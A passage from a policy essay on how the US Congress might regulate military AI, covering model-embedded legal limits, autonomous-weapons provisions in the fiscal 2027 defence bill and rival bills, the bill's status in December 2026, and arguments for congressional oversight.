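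Officials could still enter a false number or have engineers retrain the model without the rule. Both would require people to break a clear law and leave evidence, which is much better than a search nobody else knows about. The coded locks on nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, but they restrain units lower in the chain of command, whereas this kind of lock would stop leaders from acting without a court's permission.

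The list of orders a model refuses should be short. Even soldiers are only required to refuse clearly illegal orders, and a model sees less of the situation than they do. A mistaken refusal during an attack could lead to deaths. Limits on surveillance of Americans or on the use of force at home are less risky in this way, since officials rarely have to make those decisions in seconds. When battlefield orders are doubtful, a model could flag them to a commander or military lawyer instead of refusing, and that person would make the final decision.

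### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress came closest to writing such rules in its defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year. The House and Senate versions differ in how much they leave the Pentagon to decide.

| | House | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The Pentagon must update its own policy within a year | Detailed requirements become law |
| Responsibility | Procedures must identify who authorises, supervises and ends a use of force | Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" |
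| Failures | A programme to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Speeding up adoption | A framework for deploying new models rapidly | A department-wide system for AI agents |

The Senate text keeps the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but specifies more of what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control if it failed. The system would also have to record how it selected its targets, which would help investigators after a mistaken strike. The text prohibits using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It omits the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill.

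These rules regulate autonomous weapons without prohibiting them. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of such weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. The text is also less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic proposals. That is a serious omission because Anthropic's main complaint about surveillance, in its dispute with the Pentagon, was that the law was out of date. Basumallik and colleagues add that the Senate text does not mention the Pentagon's existing power to waive its review of autonomous weapons, so officials might argue that the power survives.

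Some less prominent provisions of the U.S. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would protect people who act as checks on the state's power. Its table of contents lists sections on whistleblower protection, on telling Congress when generals and admirals lose their posts early, and on exempting retired service members from military offences that affect political speech. The exemption would help people like Senator Mark Kelly, the retired navy captain whom Hegseth censured. Other sections cover competition in AI purchasing and adding alternative models to the Pentagon's AI platform.

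Several separate bills deal with the same subject:

- Kelly's own proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would make the testing office publish its standards for AI in autonomous weapons, in unclassified form as far as practicable. The defence secretary would report to Congress twice a year after an initial report.
- A U.S. Senate bill text (2026) on Senator Chris Coons's website would sort systems into two levels, according to how much danger they would pose to people if they failed to act as designed.
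- Representative Don Beyer's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), would require "appropriate levels of human command responsibility".
- Senator Adam Schiff began drafting limits on AI surveillance and fully autonomous weapons in March, during the Anthropic dispute, according to The Hill's *Schiff steps into AI guardrail fight* (2026).

How much such laws restrain the state depends on their wording. S. 4682, a Senate bill, would require that operators be able to supervise and stop weapons, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could argue that a fast drone with no radio link meets that standard even though nobody can call it back.

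### Where the bill stood in December

The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. The Senate never began debating its own, because a procedural vote on 14 July failed 50 to 46. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, objected to the bill's cost and to Trump's military actions involving Iran.

Leaders of the two chambers then negotiated a final version. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval they needed agreed to attach three bills restricting sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. People familiar with the talks expected the leaders to release the text within days. As of 5 December, the bill was not law, and it was unclear what would happen to its rules on autonomous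 weapons. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so some version is likely to pass. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reports that leaders were also considering merging it with the bill that funds the government.

Without waiting for the result, the Pentagon published a timetable on 3 December for setting up its new autonomous warfare command by October 2027, even though support for the command in Congress looked doubtful.

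If the final text omits the Senate's rules, their supporters will have another chance after Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. Greenberg Traurig expects Jack Reed to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee (*Defense Readout*, 2026), and the Senate's rules largely follow a bill that he and Coons introduced in June. Reed would control the committee's agenda, but enacting the rules would still require Republican support or the president's signature. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats with the minimum majorities would be 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

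Congress does not need the president's signature to conduct oversight. Committee chairs can demand contracts, call witnesses and issue subpoenas, and Democrats have promised to use these powers to investigate AI companies, surveillance and Pentagon contracts. Disputes over jurisdiction could slow them down. Some incoming chairs have lobbied against a special committee on AI because it would take work from their own committees. A new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety plans to help Congress respond quickly when an AI system fails or is compromised.

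### Should Congress write the rules?

Rozenshtein argues that Congress, rather than the Pentagon or Anthropic, should set the rules for military AI, and that the dispute happened because Congress had not done so. Anthropic would probably have been more comfortable selling to the military if there had been guidelines on surveillance and autonomous weapons. This is convincing about surveillance but less so about weapons, because Amodei also doubted that the models were reliable enough, and a law requiring tests would not make them more reliable.

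Unlike the other two candidates, Congress debates in public, represents both parties, and can bind every supplier and every future defence secretary. Its rules would also take effect through existing contracts. A ban on analysing purchased data about Americans, for example, would immediately narrow what every "any lawful use" contract allows. A soldier or analyst who doubted an order could then cite a definite rule, and a court could enforce it.

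The usual reply is that legislation is too slow, and last year's defence law supports that view. Congress told the Pentagon to create a standard method for assessing its AI models, but the method is not due until June 2027, and the first assessments of major systems not until January 2028. Developers release new frontier models many times a year. Hegseth, by contrast, gave officials 180 days to change the terms of every AI contract.

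Congress can act faster when it agrees on a clear target. It banned the Pentagon from using DeepSeek's products within a year of the company becoming widely known. If Congress regulates uses, it does not have to predict how the technology will develop, since a rule against tracking Americans without a warrant applies to this year's model and the next. More technical rules could expire after one or two years, as Basumallik and colleagues suggest, which would force legislators to revisit them. They could do so in the annual defence bill.

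Classified use is harder to oversee. The Pentagon can brief the defence committees in secret, but members cannot freely tell the public what they learn, and they depend on officials to tell them what to ask about. Last year's law also counts an AI system as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a powerful model used by a dozen planners could escape the required assessment. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about this kind of exclusive access. Congress could close the gap by counting any system that helps to select targets or monitors Americans as major, however few people use it. It could also give inspectors direct access to these systems' records instead of summaries that the Pentagon prepares.
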